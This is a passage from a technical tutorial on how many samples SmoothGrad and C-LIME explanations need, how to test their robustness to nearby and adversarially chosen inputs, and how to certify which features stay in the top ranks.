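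Centring the copies solves the problem only in expectation. Suppose the code subtracts x from every copy but fits no intercept, and the model always outputs 1. The average of the noise is never exactly zero in a finite sample, so the regression gives nonzero coefficients to features that have no effect. With 15 features, σ = 0.1 and n = 1,000, the resulting explanation has a length of about 1.2. With an intercept, the explanation is exactly zero, so the code should always include one.

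### What the experiments found

Agarwal and colleagues tested convergence on three small problems. The first is a simulated dataset of 1,000 points with two features and two Gaussian classes, centred on (−1, −1) and (1, 1). The second is a bankruptcy dataset of 10,503 Polish companies, and the third has 12,330 visits to an online shop, with 11 continuous features. They trained two-layer networks on 80% of each dataset and explained the predictions for the rest.

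The networks' test accuracies were 99.5%, 96.3% and 99.8%. The first accuracy is puzzling because no classifier can average more than about 92% on two clouds that overlap as much as the description implies. The classes in the actual data were probably further apart, which would make the simulated problem even easier.

In the equivalence test, SmoothGrad and C-LIME agreed closely at about 100 samples, as measured by the sum of the absolute differences between their coefficients. Both methods' sampling errors contribute to this sum, so close agreement suggests that both sampled explanations were close to the expected one. This assumes that the methods did not share their noisy copies, because errors from shared copies could partly cancel.

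A hundred samples is far fewer than 128,000 times C, and Agarwal and colleagues conclude that explanations approach their expected values with far fewer samples in practice than the theory predicts. This is encouraging for similar models, but all three problems use very small, smooth networks with at most 15 features, so a user with 500 features or a tree ensemble should not rely on 100 samples.

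Agarwal and colleagues then varied the noise on the bankruptcy data, using variances of 0.01, 0.1 and 1 (σ of 0.1, 0.32 and 1). Both methods converged faster with narrower noise, and so did the robustness measure in their test with neighbouring inputs. Theorem 3 predicts the opposite for small σ. They suspected that the discrepancy came from their style of proof, which needs a worst-case bound on the inverse of a matrix estimated from the samples.

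In another test, they compared the bankruptcy network with a version trained for only 16 epochs (passes through the training data) instead of 60. The less-trained version had an accuracy of 86% instead of 96%, and its explanations converged more slowly. They do not explain this result, and a single pair of networks cannot show that accuracy is the cause. Longer training may have made the network more confident, in which case its probabilities would be nearly flat around most inputs, and both the explanations and their errors would be small. Dividing the distance by the length of the explanation would have tested this.

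### Why narrower noise can need fewer samples

A different calculation explains the results for σ. Let e be the misfit, the root-mean-square error of the expected C-LIME fit. It is the same quantity that gave the local bound √2·e/σ² on the slope of the explanation. The sampling error follows in four steps:

1. Write each noisy copy as x + σz, with z standard normal, and regress the outputs on z. The values of z do not depend on σ, so narrow noise does not make this regression any harder.
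2. Split the outputs into the best linear fit and a remainder of size e. The regression reproduces the linear part exactly, so only the remainder causes errors.
3. Each coefficient is then off by about e/√n.
4. To get coefficients per unit of the original features, divide by σ. With d features, the error has a length of about

$$\|\text{C-LIME}_n(x) - \text{C-LIME}(x)\|_2 \approx \frac{e\sqrt{d}}{\sigma\sqrt{n}}$$

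The formula contains neither ‖x‖ nor an unknown constant. If the outputs lie between −1 and 1, e is at most 1. In the example with 15 features, a root-mean-square error of 0.1 then requires at most about 1,500 samples at σ = 1 and 150,000 at σ = 0.1. Even in this worst case, reducing σ by a factor of ten multiplies n by a hundred, compared with a million in Theorem 3.

For most models e also depends on σ. A smooth model is closer to linear near x, and for small σ its misfit e is about σ²‖H‖/√2, where H is the matrix of second derivatives and ‖H‖ is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The sampling error is then proportional to σ, so narrower noise reduces it. The networks in the experiments count as smooth here because they used the ELU activation, whose slope has no jumps.

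Suppose instead that the model returns only labels, 0 on one side of a straight decision boundary and 1 on the other, and that x lies exactly on the boundary. However narrow the noise, half of the copies fall on each side, so e stays at 0.30. The table compares this classifier with a quadratic model that has ‖H‖ = 1, for 15 features and n = 1,000.

| σ | Error, quadratic model | Error, label-only model | Error relative to the explanation's length, label-only model |
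|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.097 | 0.037 | 9.3% |
| 0.3 | 0.029 | 0.12 | 9.3% |
| 0.1 | 0.0097 | 0.37 | 9.3% |

For the label-only model, narrower noise increases the error and the explanation's length by the same factor, so the relative error stays the same. With a fixed ε, σ = 0.1 would need a hundred times as many samples as σ = 1, but if ε is set to 10% of the explanation's length, the same n is enough at every σ. A ReLU network at a kink falls between the two cases, since e shrinks in proportion to σ and the absolute error does not change.

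For every model, n has to grow in proportion to the number of features, d, to keep the error constant. Chugh, Prasad and Shah (2026), in *Informative Perturbation Selection for Uncertainty-Aware Post-hoc Explanations*, also find that n grows linearly with d, and logarithmically with 1/δ, for EAGLE, a method that selects each new perturbed sample for the information it adds. They assume that the model is linear apart from independent Gaussian noise. A trained network usually returns the same output for the same input, so the term they treat as noise is instead the misfit between the network and the linear model.

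Narrow sampling can be a problem when the features are not continuous. Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026), in *Probabilistic Linear Explanations*, fit sparse linear explanations to true-or-false features, using samples that randomly flip each feature of the input. For the faster of their two algorithms, the sample size in the guarantee grows exponentially with a parameter that concentrates the samples around the input. When that parameter is 5, each feature flips in only 0.7% of the samples, and about half of all runs with 100 samples never flip a given feature. Gaussian noise, by contrast, changes every feature in every sample, and narrowing it only makes the changes smaller.

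### Which method needs fewer samples

The two methods differ most clearly on a linear model. SmoothGrad is exact with a single sample, but C-LIME needs d + 1 samples to be exact because it has to determine d coefficients and an intercept. For a 224 × 224 colour image, that means 150,529 queries.

With fewer samples, infinitely many linear functions fit the outputs perfectly. Regression software often returns the one with the shortest coefficient vector, without warning. For 15 features and 8 samples, this solution retains on average 47% of the squared length of the true coefficients. For the image and 50 samples, it retains 0.03%, and the result looks like noise even though the model is linear.

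With slightly more than d + 1 samples, the fit is unique but unstable if the model is not linear. Replacing n with n − d − 2 makes the error formula more accurate. With 15 features and 20 samples, the corrected formula gives an error of 2.2e/σ instead of 0.9e/σ.

A user can also skip the regression and calculate cov(a, f(a))/σ² directly from the samples. This works with any n but loses the advantage of step 2, because the linear part of the model now causes errors too. On a linear model with 15 features, the error is still about 13% of the explanation's length at n = 1,000, whereas the regression is exact from n = 16.

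For a quadratic model and large n, C-LIME needs (d + 4)/2 times as many samples as SmoothGrad to reach the same accuracy. With d = 15 features, that is 9.5 times as many. This fits the experiments of Agarwal and colleagues, in which SmoothGrad converged faster.

When a model is steep, C-LIME can instead need fewer samples than SmoothGrad. At one noise width from the steep rise, SmoothGrad needs about 12,000 samples for a tolerance of 0.2, while C-LIME needs about 300. Few of the noisy copies land on the rise, where the gradient is large, but C-LIME can also use the copies on either side because their predictions differ. C-LIME can therefore be the better choice for a model with few features and abrupt changes in output, even when the user has access to gradients.

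Standard LIME's default number of samples can also be too small when there are many features. *Global explainability of a deep abstaining classifier* (2025) describes a classifier of pathology reports with up to 3,000 tokens (words or parts of words). With LIME's default of 5,000 perturbed samples, the explanations changed from run to run. After rerunning LIME on hundreds of reports, the researchers settled on about 50,000 samples. This increased the time per report from a few seconds to a few minutes. Under the C-LIME formula, raising n from 5,000 to 50,000 with 3,000 features would reduce the error by a factor of almost five, but the comparison is rough because text LIME removes words instead of adding Gaussian noise.

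### A pilot run

The misfit and the gradient variance differ between models, between inputs and between noise widths. Users can estimate them for their own case:

1. **Run a pilot** with n₀ perturbed samples at the chosen σ. Use at least 500, and for C-LIME also at least 10 per feature.
2. **Estimate the standard error of each coefficient.** For SmoothGrad, this is the standard deviation of that partial derivative over the samples, divided by √n₀. For C-LIME, regression software reports it.
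3. **Combine them.** The square root of the sum of the squared standard errors is the total standard error, SE₀.
4. **Choose ε** as a fraction of the length of the pilot explanation, for example 10%.
5. **Calculate the sample size** for a failure probability of about 5%:

$$n = n_0\left(\frac{2\,SE_0}{\varepsilon}\right)^2$$

6. **Draw n fresh samples**, calculate the explanation, and report its standard errors along with n and σ.

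Suppose a pilot with 500 samples gives an explanation of length 0.50 and a total standard error of 0.06. For ε = 0.05, the user needs 500 × (2 × 0.06/0.05)² = 2,880 samples. The factor of 2 is right for a single feature but larger than needed when many features contribute to the error. If 15 features contribute equally, a factor of 1.3 is enough, and the user needs only about 1,200 samples.

Sampling noise makes the pilot explanation longer. If the model does not depend on any feature, the expected explanation is zero, but any noise in the outputs still produces a pilot explanation about as long as SE₀. When the pilot explanation is shorter than about twice SE₀, the user cannot tell the explanation from zero and should increase n₀ before choosing ε.

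C-LIME users should choose the robust (heteroscedasticity-consistent) standard errors that many statistics packages offer. Ordinary standard errors assume that the misfit is equally large at every distance from x, but a curved model deviates most from the fitted line at distant copies, which also influence the slope most. For f(x) = x²/2, the ordinary standard error is too small by a factor of 2.2, so n would be too small by a factor of 5. With more features, the effect on the total error is weaker, about 13% for a quadratic model with 15 features. Chugh and colleagues' uncertainty estimates for each coefficient make a similar assumption when all samples are weighted equally.

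A pilot can also miss a rare steep spot, as about half of the 50-sample SmoothGrad runs did in the model with the steep rise. The estimated standard error is then zero, so by the formula, no more samples are needed. With 500 samples, 0.2% of pilots miss the spot. In general, if none of 500 copies lands on a steep spot, the spot may still cover up to 0.6% of all copies, at 95% confidence. With a gradient of 100, it could add as much as 0.6 to the explanation.

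A strict guarantee must allow for this uncertainty. *Sharp Empirical Bernstein Bounds for the Variance of Bounded Random Variables* (2025) derives upper limits for a variance estimated from a sample and explains how to extend them to vectors. These limits require a known maximum length for the vectors, so SmoothGrad users need M again, but it matters much less than in the bound based on M alone because its contribution shrinks as the pilot grows.

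It is better to fix n after the pilot than to check the standard error every few samples and stop as soon as it looks small enough. The estimated standard error fluctuates, so stopping this way tends to happen when the estimate is too low.

If the user cares only about the ranking of the features, the number of samples should depend on how stable that ranking is rather than on the total error. Ordering two coefficients of 0.30 and 0.28 reliably requires a standard error well below 0.02, but far fewer samples are enough to rank a coefficient of 0.05 below both. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) measures the stability of LIME's rankings by running it several times with fresh perturbations and averaging the Spearman rank correlation over all pairs of runs. A value of 1 means that every run ranks the features identically. The same check works for SmoothGrad and C-LIME, but the correlation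 counts all ranks equally. When many coefficients are near zero, it can be low because those features change places between runs, even though the top few stay the same. A user who reports only the top five features should instead count how often each of them appears in the top five across the runs.

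## Testing whether a computed explanation is robust

To test whether an explanation is robust, a user computes it at an input x and at a nearby input x′, then measures the distance between the two results. Part of that distance comes from the change in the input and part from random sampling, so the user has to separate the two.

### The noise floor

Let h(x) be the expected explanation at x and hₙ(x) the sampled one. We can get from hₙ(x) to hₙ(x′) in three steps:

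1. From hₙ(x) to h(x), a distance of at most ε.
2. From h(x) to h(x′), at most L‖x − x′‖.
3. From h(x′) to hₙ(x′), at most ε.

The direct distance cannot be longer than this detour, so

$$\|h_n(x) - h_n(x')\|_2 \;\le\; L\,\|x - x'\|_2 + 2\varepsilon,$$

unless one of the two sampled explanations exceeds its tolerance. The first term shrinks to zero as the inputs approach each other, but the second does not. If the code draws fresh noise for every explanation, two runs at the same input give different results even though the distance between the inputs is zero. No finite L allows that, so a sampled explanation with fresh noise has no Lipschitz constant. The difference between two such runs is the noise floor.

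The function f(x) = |x| shows how large the floor can be. With σ = 1, the expected SmoothGrad explanation is 0 at x = 0 and 0.008 at x′ = 0.01. Each sampled gradient is −1 or 1, so an average of 50 has a standard deviation of 0.14, and the difference between two independent averages has a standard deviation of 0.2. This noise is 25 times the change the user wants to measure. Reducing it to 0.008, the size of the change itself, takes about 31,400 samples per explanation.

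A user can estimate the true change between the explanations of x and x′ by averaging squared distances over many comparisons, each with fresh noise. If the gradients scatter about equally at both inputs, the mean squared distance between the two explanations is the squared true change plus the mean squared distance between repeated runs at x. Suppose repeated runs at x differ by 0.20 (root mean square) and runs at x and x′ differ by 0.22. The true change is then √(0.22² − 0.20²) ≈ 0.09, whereas subtracting the distances without squaring them would give 0.02.

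### Fresh or shared noise

Another way to reduce the sampling error is to use the same noise values at both inputs. In the example, the gradient at a noisy copy changes only if the copy crosses zero when the input moves from 0 to 0.01, which has a 0.4% chance of happening for each copy. With 50 shared noise values, the estimated difference is exactly zero in 82% of runs, and in nearly all the others a single crossing shifts the average by 0.04. Over many seeds, the differences average the correct value, 0.008, with a standard deviation of 0.018 instead of 0.2. About 250 samples now give the precision that required 31,400 with fresh noise.

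C-LIME gains even more from shared noise here because it uses only the model's outputs, which change gradually where the gradient jumps. With the same 50 noise values at both inputs, it gives a difference of 0.008 with a standard deviation of about 0.0009. For a ReLU network, C-LIME with shared noise can therefore be better for measuring how much the expected explanation changes, even if the user reports SmoothGrad explanations.

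However, shared noise hides the noise floor. It cancels errors that the two explanations have in common, so the comparison measures the effect of changing the input but not the accuracy of either explanation. In the 82% of runs with no difference, the sampled explanation could be 0.2 at both inputs, when the expected values are 0 and 0.008, and another seed might give −0.1. A user who sees no difference might therefore wrongly conclude that the explanation is perfectly stable.

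Shared noise does not make SmoothGrad Lipschitz either, as we saw for the single ReLU unit. Rounding off the kink, as in √(x² + 0.0001), replaces each jump with a steep slope. When one of the 50 noisy copies lies on the bend, the sampled explanation changes at a rate of at least 2 per unit, compared with 0.80 for the expected explanation. For a smooth model, the only general bound on how fast a shared-noise SmoothGrad explanation changes is the Lipschitz constant of the plain gradient, which may be very large.

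### Fixed and adversarial neighbours

Both sample-size results of Agarwal and colleagues apply to an input x, and to a neighbour x′, fixed before the noise is drawn. They do not apply if an adversary sees the noise and then searches for a neighbour where the average computed with that noise is far from its expected value.

Suppose each of a model's 100 features adds a small ripple, 0.03·sin(100xⱼ), to an otherwise linear output. The ripple contributes 3·cos(100xⱼ) to the partial derivative for feature j. With σ = 0.1, this contribution almost vanishes from the expected explanation. An average of 50 samples still contains a remainder for each feature, which oscillates as xⱼ changes and has an average amplitude of 0.38.

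At a fixed input, these remainders have random signs and mostly cancel when we sum the coefficients of all 100 features, so the sum is off by about 3. An adversary who knows the noise can calculate where each remainder is in its oscillation and make every remainder positive by shifting each feature by at most 0.031. The sum is then off by about 38, although the expected explanation has not changed. If the user draws fresh noise at the shifted input, the error falls back to about 3.

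A guarantee against such an adversary must hold for all neighbours at once. One way to get this is to cover the region around x with a fine grid of points and require the sampled explanation to be accurate at every one. In the tabular case, with 15 features and neighbours up to 0.39 away, a grid that comes within 0.039 of every neighbour needs up to 21¹⁵ points. The required n depends on the failure probability only through its logarithm, so for a tolerance of 0.1M it rises from 1,190 to about 11,800. The result extends to neighbours between grid points if the model's gradient barely changes over a distance of 0.039. For a 224 × 224 colour image, with a grid equally fine relative to the size of the region, the same calculation gives 92 million samples.

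C-LIME has a more useful guarantee when the noise is shared. If the input moves by D and the model has no jumps, each of the n outputs changes by at most MD. The regression can amplify these changes only by an amount that depends on the noise, so

$$\|\text{C-LIME}_n(x) - \text{C-LIME}_n(x')\|_2 \;\le\; \frac{\sqrt{n}}{s_{\min}}\cdot\frac{M}{\sigma}\,D$$

for every neighbour at distance D, including one chosen by an adversary who knows the noise. Here s_min is the smallest singular value of the table of standard normal noise values, with n rows and d columns, after subtracting each column's average. A user can calculate it before querying the model. With 15 features and 1,000 samples, the factor √n/s_min is about 1.14, but with 20 samples it is around 9. The inequality limits how far the sampled explanation moves, not how far it is from the expected one.

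The right seed policy therefore depends on who might choose the inputs. Drawing fresh noise after the input arrives prevents an adversary from exploiting a particular average, but repeated explanations of the same input will differ slightly. A fixed seed makes explanations reproducible. Keeping it secret offers limited protection, because an adversary who can request explanations can search by trial and error for a nearby input with a very different explanation, without learning the seed.

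### The 2021 test with random neighbours

For their neighbour test, Agarwal and colleagues drew 10 random neighbours of each test input, with a variance of 0.01 per feature, and used σ² = 1 for all the explanations. For each input, they took the largest L1 distance (the sum of the absolute differences between coefficients) between its explanation and a neighbour's, then averaged these distances over all test inputs.

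This average fell as the number of samples grew. SmoothGrad levelled off close to zero at about 200 samples, while C-LIME needed more samples and levelled off at a higher value. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that both methods are robust and that SmoothGrad is more robust for the same number of samples.

The second conclusion needs care because the two methods have the same expected explanation on these smooth networks, so with enough samples both curves must level off at the same height. The remaining gap between them is mostly sampling error, which is larger for C-LIME. It is unclear from the description of the test whether an input and its neighbours used the same noise samples. If they did not, both curves fall largely because sampling error shrinks, and only the height at which they level off reflects the robustness of the expected explanation.

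Taking the largest of 10 distances also raises the distance expected from sampling noise alone. For f(x) = |x| at x = 0 with 50 samples, two independent explanations of the same input differ by 0.16 on average, while the largest difference between one explanation and 10 independent repeats averages 0.34. A user who reports the maximum over 10 neighbours should therefore compare it with the maximum over 10 repeats.

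Random neighbours also tend to miss the directions in which the explanation changes most. For example, f(x) = |uᵀx| is the absolute value of a weighted sum of 15 features, where the weight vector u has length 1. Its explanation changes only when the input moves along u. A random neighbour from the 2021 test is typically 0.39 away, but only about 0.10 of that is along u. From a point where the weighted sum is zero, moving to a typical random neighbour changes the expected explanation by about 0.08, and moving to whichever of 10 neighbours has the most different explanation changes it by about 0.15. Moving 0.39 along u changes it by 0.30.

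The gap widens with the number of features, d. For small moves in such a model, the worst neighbour changes the explanation about √d times as much as a typical random neighbour at the same distance, which is 3.9 times for 15 features and 388 times for the image. Drawing more random neighbours hardly helps to find the worst one in high dimensions, because almost all of them lie in directions nearly perpendicular to u.

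### Searching for the worst neighbour

Baniecki and Biecek (2023), in *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence*, describe the basic search, which goes back to Ghorbani and colleagues. It starts at x and repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that changes the explanation most, while keeping the total change to each feature below a limit and the predicted class the same. *Manifold Integrated Gradients* (2024) distinguishes two common goals. A top-k attack lowers the scores of the k highest-ranked features, while a targeted attack tries to reproduce an explanation the attacker chose in advance.

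For gradient-based explanations, choosing the step requires second derivatives of the model. These are zero almost everywhere in a ReLU network, so attackers usually replace the ReLU units with a smooth approximation during the search. C-LIME with fixed noise does not need this replacement. Its coefficients are weighted sums of the model's outputs at the noisy copies of the input, so the gradients at those copies are enough to find the best step.

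*Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* (Wang, Ramkumar and colleagues, 2020) tested top-k and targeted attacks on SmoothGrad itself, using 500 images each from CIFAR-10 and a flower dataset and 1,000 from ImageNet, with four limits on the change per pixel. SmoothGrad resisted the attacks better than the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients on most of the paper's measures. This is better evidence than a random-neighbour test, but a failed search does not prove that no bad neighbour exists. The paper also notes that an adversary may find a neighbour where the model behaves so differently that the chosen σ is too small to compensate.

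The same experiments suggest that a neighbour found by attacking the plain gradient is an unreliable test of SmoothGrad, since attacks transferred less well between methods when the model was smoother. Attacking the plain gradient takes much less computation than attacking an average over many copies, but the transferred neighbour may leave SmoothGrad unchanged simply because the search targeted a different explanation. Baniecki and Biecek show a similar case, in which averaging several explanation methods resisted an attack on one of them, but a convincing test would have attacked the combined explanation.

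Few published searches average over SmoothGrad's noise with a known seed. Wang, Fredrikson and Datta (2021) ran one in *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal*. They gave the search the random seed and used the same 50 noise vectors for all 500 images and the neighbours it found. At each of up to 40 steps, they combined the gradients from all 50 noisy copies of the image before moving, and kept the result within a distance of 3.0 from the original. The search stopped once fewer than 10% of the copies kept their original prediction. A full run therefore takes about 2,000 gradient calculations per image, compared with 50 for one explanation.

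The distance between the SmoothGrad explanations of the original and the neighbour shrank as σ grew, as their theory predicts. But the search was designed to find the nearest decision boundary, so it maximised the change in the prediction rather than in the explanation. Other neighbours at the same distance could have had more different explanations. A successful search also ends with a changed prediction, and most definitions of robustness exclude pairs with different predictions. As in Ye and Farnia's comparison, some of the trend could also come from wider noise shortening the explanations. The experiment is most useful as a template for searching with known noise.

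More recent benchmarks have improved the search procedure, but mostly for other explanation methods. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* scales both explanations to length 1 before measuring the distance between them. The search takes 10 steps for gradient-based methods and subtracts a small penalty for changes in the model's log-probabilities. For a ResNet50 with ordinary training on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, the average distance was 0.61, or roughly 35 degrees. Training with a learning rate close to the highest stable value reduced it to 0.10, or about 6 degrees. These figures are for plain gradients. SmoothGrad is not among the six gradient-based methods the paper names, but the paper reports that robustness after smoothing usually correlates with robustness before it.

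The same paper shows that the choice between random and searched neighbours can change which model looks more robust. Under the search, training with sharpness-aware minimisation did clearly worse than training with a direct penalty on the gradient, with distances of 0.30 and 0.11 respectively. Under random perturbations, the two methods were competitive. A user who picks a model for its stability under random perturbations may pick one that is easier to attack.

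A user without access to gradients can still search by querying the model. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026), a study of classifiers for cybersecurity, lists several such methods, including Square Attack, which tries random changes and keeps those that help, and ZOO, which estimates gradients from small differences in the output. Researchers designed these methods to change predictions, but a random search works just as well when its score is the change in a C-LIME explanation. According to the paper, AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks, exposed inflated claims of robustness across the literature. Someone testing an explanation should likewise use more than one search and start each from several points.

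For a model with few features, the user can use the samples behind a SmoothGrad explanation to choose where to start searching. The samples give an estimate of the matrix of rates behind the single-input bounds, and the matrix's leading right singular vector is the direction in which the explanation changes fastest. In the example with |uᵀx| and 1,000 samples, the estimated direction is about 8 degrees from u, so a single step of 0.39 along it produces nearly all of the possible change. With many more features than samples, the estimate is mostly noise and the user has to search step by step.

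### Which pairs and distances to count

A robustness test should compare an input with neighbours that get the same prediction, because an explanation should change when the model's behaviour does. Small random changes to the input do not ensure that the prediction stays the same. When Kiourti and colleagues added uniform noise between −0.05 and 0.05 to an image, the network misclassified about half of the resulting images. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.04, it classified about 25 of 1,000 correctly.

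Kiourti and colleagues also require each neighbour's score for the predicted class to stay within a set distance of the original image's score. To find such neighbours, they train a small generative network for each image. Training takes 46 seconds for a CIFAR-10 image and about 3 minutes for a 224 × 224 image. Most users will find it simpler to discard random neighbours whose scores differ too much and report how many they discarded.

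In their comparison, SmoothGrad was the second most robust method but had the lowest fidelity. They measured fidelity by replacing random sets of pixels with a baseline and checking whether the explanation predicted the drop in the model's score. These changes are much larger than one noise width, so low fidelity on this test does not mean that SmoothGrad describes the smoothed model badly within that width. Still, the result is a good reason to report fidelity next to any robustness score.

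The model's accuracy also matters if the user has modified the model. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, replacing the ReLU units of a trained ResNet50 with smoother ones gave the best robustness score, 0.00, but the network's accuracy dropped to 10%, the same as guessing among ten classes.

The distance measure should match the claim being tested. L is defined for straight-line (L2) distance, so a comparison with the theoretical bound should use L2 distance between explanations that have not been rescaled. The L1 distance used in the 2021 test can be up to √d times larger than the L2 distance. The relative change or the overlap of the top features is a better guide to whether a reader would notice the change.

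### A protocol

1. Before running anything, choose σ, n, the distance measure and the size of input change that matters in practice. Decide whether the explanations will use fresh noise or a fixed seed once they are in use.
2. Explain the same input 20 times with fresh noise. The root-mean-square distance between pairs of runs is the noise floor. If it is already too large for the intended use, increase n before continuing.
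3. Draw random neighbours of the chosen size, discard those with a different prediction, and explain the rest with fresh noise. Subtract the squared noise floor from the mean squared distance. If little is left, switch to shared noise, repeat with several seeds, and average the differences between the explanations before measuring their length.
4. Search for the worst neighbour at the same distance. To test the expected explanation, draw new noise at every step of the search. To test a system with a fixed seed, search with that seed.
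5. Explain x and the neighbour found by the search again, using new noise and a larger n. A change that disappears was specific to the noise used in the search.
6. Compare the result with L‖x − x′‖ + 2ε, using the corrected value of L. If the measured change often exceeds this limit, look for an error in M or in the code, or for jumps in the model's output.

The following table gives the protocol's results for f(x) = |uᵀx| with 15 features, σ = 1 and n = 1,000, at a point where the weighted sum is zero. All neighbours are about 0.39 from that point.

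| Comparison | Difference between explanations |
|---|---|
| Same input, fresh noise (noise floor) | 0.045 |
| Typical random neighbour, fresh noise | 0.09 |
| Typical random neighbour, after subtracting the floor | 0.08 |
| Most different of 10 random neighbours, without sampling noise | 0.15 |
| Neighbour found by searching, checked with fresh noise | 0.30 |
| Theoretical limit for the expected explanation | 0.31 |

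Here the search comes close to the theoretical limit, so the user knows that the limit is realistic. For most models the gap will be wide, and the true worst case lies somewhere within it. The test report should therefore give the search result with the number of steps and starting points.

An explanation can pass all of these tests and still mislead if an adversary built the model. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes an attack by Slack and colleagues in which a model discriminates on real data but behaves harmlessly on the artificial inputs that LIME generates, so the explanations look harmless too. Comparing the explanations of neighbouring inputs would not reveal the problem, because the noisy copies of every neighbour are also artificial. An auditor who doesn't trust the model's owner should also check how well the explanation predicts the model's outputs on real records close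 to x.

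## Certifying which features stay on top

Most readers of an explanation look at which features rank highest, or at a heat map rescaled so that the largest value gets full brightness. A Lipschitz constant limits how far the explanation moves as a whole, but even a small movement can swap two features that are nearly tied. Several researchers have therefore developed certificates for the ranking. A certificate is a computed lower bound on how much of an explanation stays the same under any input change up to a stated size.

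### Near ties

When the input moves by a distance D, the gap between two coefficients of the expected explanation can change by up to √2·LD, because one can fall while the other rises. For a model with outputs between 0 and 1 and σ = 1, L is at most 0.484. At D = 0.05, the gap can change by up to 0.034, so coefficients of 0.20 and 0.16 keep their order, but 0.20 and 0.18 may swap. At D = 0.39, the distance in the earlier tabular example, the order is guaranteed only if the gap exceeds 0.27. Few pairs of features have a gap that large, because the expected C-LIME explanation of such a model has a norm of at most 0.40.

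A large change in values can also leave the ranking intact. If every coefficient halves, the explanation moves by half its length, but the ranking and the rescaled heat map stay the same. For this reason, Levine, Singla and Feizi (2019) argue in *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning* that the relative ranks of the scores matter for interpretation, not their absolute values.

Sampling noise alone can reorder features with nearly equal scores. In *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026) measure how far down a ranking stays stable when the same input is explained repeatedly. They run an explanation method 50 times, estimate the distribution of each feature's score, and calculate the distance between the distributions of features next to each other in the ranking. The distance is 0 if two distributions coincide and 1 if they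 do not overlap. For Gaussian scores, a gap of two standard deviations gives 0.81 and a gap of half a standard deviation gives 0.33. An explanation is k-stable if every distance between neighbouring features in its top k reaches a chosen threshold.

On random forests, LIME's k was lower than that of SHAP, another sampling-based method, for every input in two of the four datasets. In the other two, LIME's k was at least as high as SHAP's for 36% and 16% of the inputs. Measuring k doesn't involve changing the input, but users can determine from it how many ranks are worth certifying.

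### Certifying the order of two scores

Levine and colleagues certify the order of scores between 0 and 1. To get such scores from gradients, they take absolute values and divide by the largest one, separately at each noisy copy. The smoothed score s of a feature is its average over infinitely many noisy copies. We have already met the key result in another setting: Φ⁻¹(s) changes by at most 1/σ per unit of distance. Levine and colleagues prove it as follows:

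1. Treat the score at each noisy copy as the probability that a coin lands heads. The smoothed score is then the overall probability of heads.
2. Move the input by ρ in some direction. Among all rules with the same probability of heads at x, the one that loses the most gives heads on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to the movement, and tails on the other.
3. Under that rule, the boundary lies Φ⁻¹(s) noise widths from x. The movement brings it ρ/σ noise widths closer, so the smoothed score falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(s) − ρ/σ). No score can fall further.

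By the same argument, no score can rise above Φ(Φ⁻¹(s) + ρ/σ). Feature i therefore stays at least as high as feature j under every change of length up to ρ if

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(s_i) - \frac{2\rho}{\sigma}\right) \ge s_j$$

With ρ = 0.1σ, a score of 0.90 can fall as low as 0.88, and a score of 0.86 can rise as high as 0.88. A score of 0.90 is therefore certified to stay above every score that starts below 0.86. The result holds for any score between 0 and 1, so it needs no gradient bound M and no assumptions about the model. It also covers changes that an adversary chooses.

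### From pairs to the top K

To certify a group of features, Levine and colleagues count how many of the top K are still in the top K after the change. Let s₍ᵢ₎ be the i-th largest smoothed score. They certify that at least i features remain in the top K if s₍ᵢ₎ exceeds s₍₂K₋ᵢ₎ by the margin above.

Suppose fewer than i of the original top K features remained in the top K. Then at least K − i + 1 newcomers would have entered from rank K + 1 or below, so at least one must have come from rank 2K − i + 1 or below. But the certificate guarantees that the original top i features stay above that newcomer, so all i would still be in the top K, which contradicts the assumption.

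This argument only needs s₍ᵢ₎ to exceed the score at rank 2K − i + 1, so the published condition is one rank too strict. For i = K, the published condition compares a score with itself and always fails, so it can never certify that all K features remain, or that a single top feature keeps its place. One rank matters little among thousands of pixels, but it matters more in short lists. Suppose the five highest scores are 0.95, 0.90, 0.70, 0.66 and 0.30, with K = 3 and ρ = 0.5σ. The published condition certifies that one of the top three features remains, while the corrected condition certifies that two do.

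### What sampling costs the certificate

A user has only averages over n noisy copies. By Hoeffding's inequality, a bound of the Chernoff type, all d sampled scores lie within

$$c = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2d/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of their expected values, except with a probability of at most δ. To be safe, the certificate lowers the higher score by c and raises the lower one by c:

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(\hat s_i - c) - \frac{2\rho}{\sigma}\right) - c \ge \hat s_j,$$

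where the hats mark sampled scores.

The guarantee now compares the sampled map at x with the expected map at the changed input. This is useful if the user has an image that an adversary may already have altered. The clean original is then the "changed" input, and the certificate limits how much the computed map can differ from the original's expected map. Comparing two sampled maps requires a further margin, because the second map has its own sampling error.

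The table shows which scores a sampled score of 0.90 certifiably exceeds in a 224 × 224 colour image (150,528 values), with δ = 0.05 and ρ = 0.1σ. The last column assumes that the user fixed the changed input beforehand and that fresh noise is drawn there. Its total failure probability is at most 10%.

| Samples | c | Expected map at the changed input | Sampled map at the changed input |
|---|---|---|---|
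| Unlimited | 0 | Scores below 0.86 | Scores below 0.86 |
| 8,192 | 0.031 | Scores below 0.79 | Scores below 0.72 |
| 50 | 0.395 | Scores below 0.03 | None |

At the conventional 50 samples, the certificate is practically useless because two scores would have to differ by at least 0.79 for it to apply, even for a minute change in the input. Reducing the number of features, d, helps only a little because d appears inside a logarithm. A tabular model with 15 features still needs about 3,400 samples to bring c down to 0.031.

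### Sparsified SmoothGrad

Even with 8,192 samples, Levine and colleagues got certificates that guarantee almost nothing for the map they call scaled SmoothGrad. Squaring the gradients instead of taking absolute values was no better, and the best certificate covered only 0.023% of the top pixels.

The likely reason is the scaling, because dividing by the largest gradient lets one extreme pixel set the scale for the entire map. If its gradient is 50 times as large as an ordinary pixel's, the ordinary pixel gets a score of 0.02, which is less than the sampling error of 0.031. With ρ = 0.1σ, a score below about 0.08 cannot be certified as ranking above even a score of zero.

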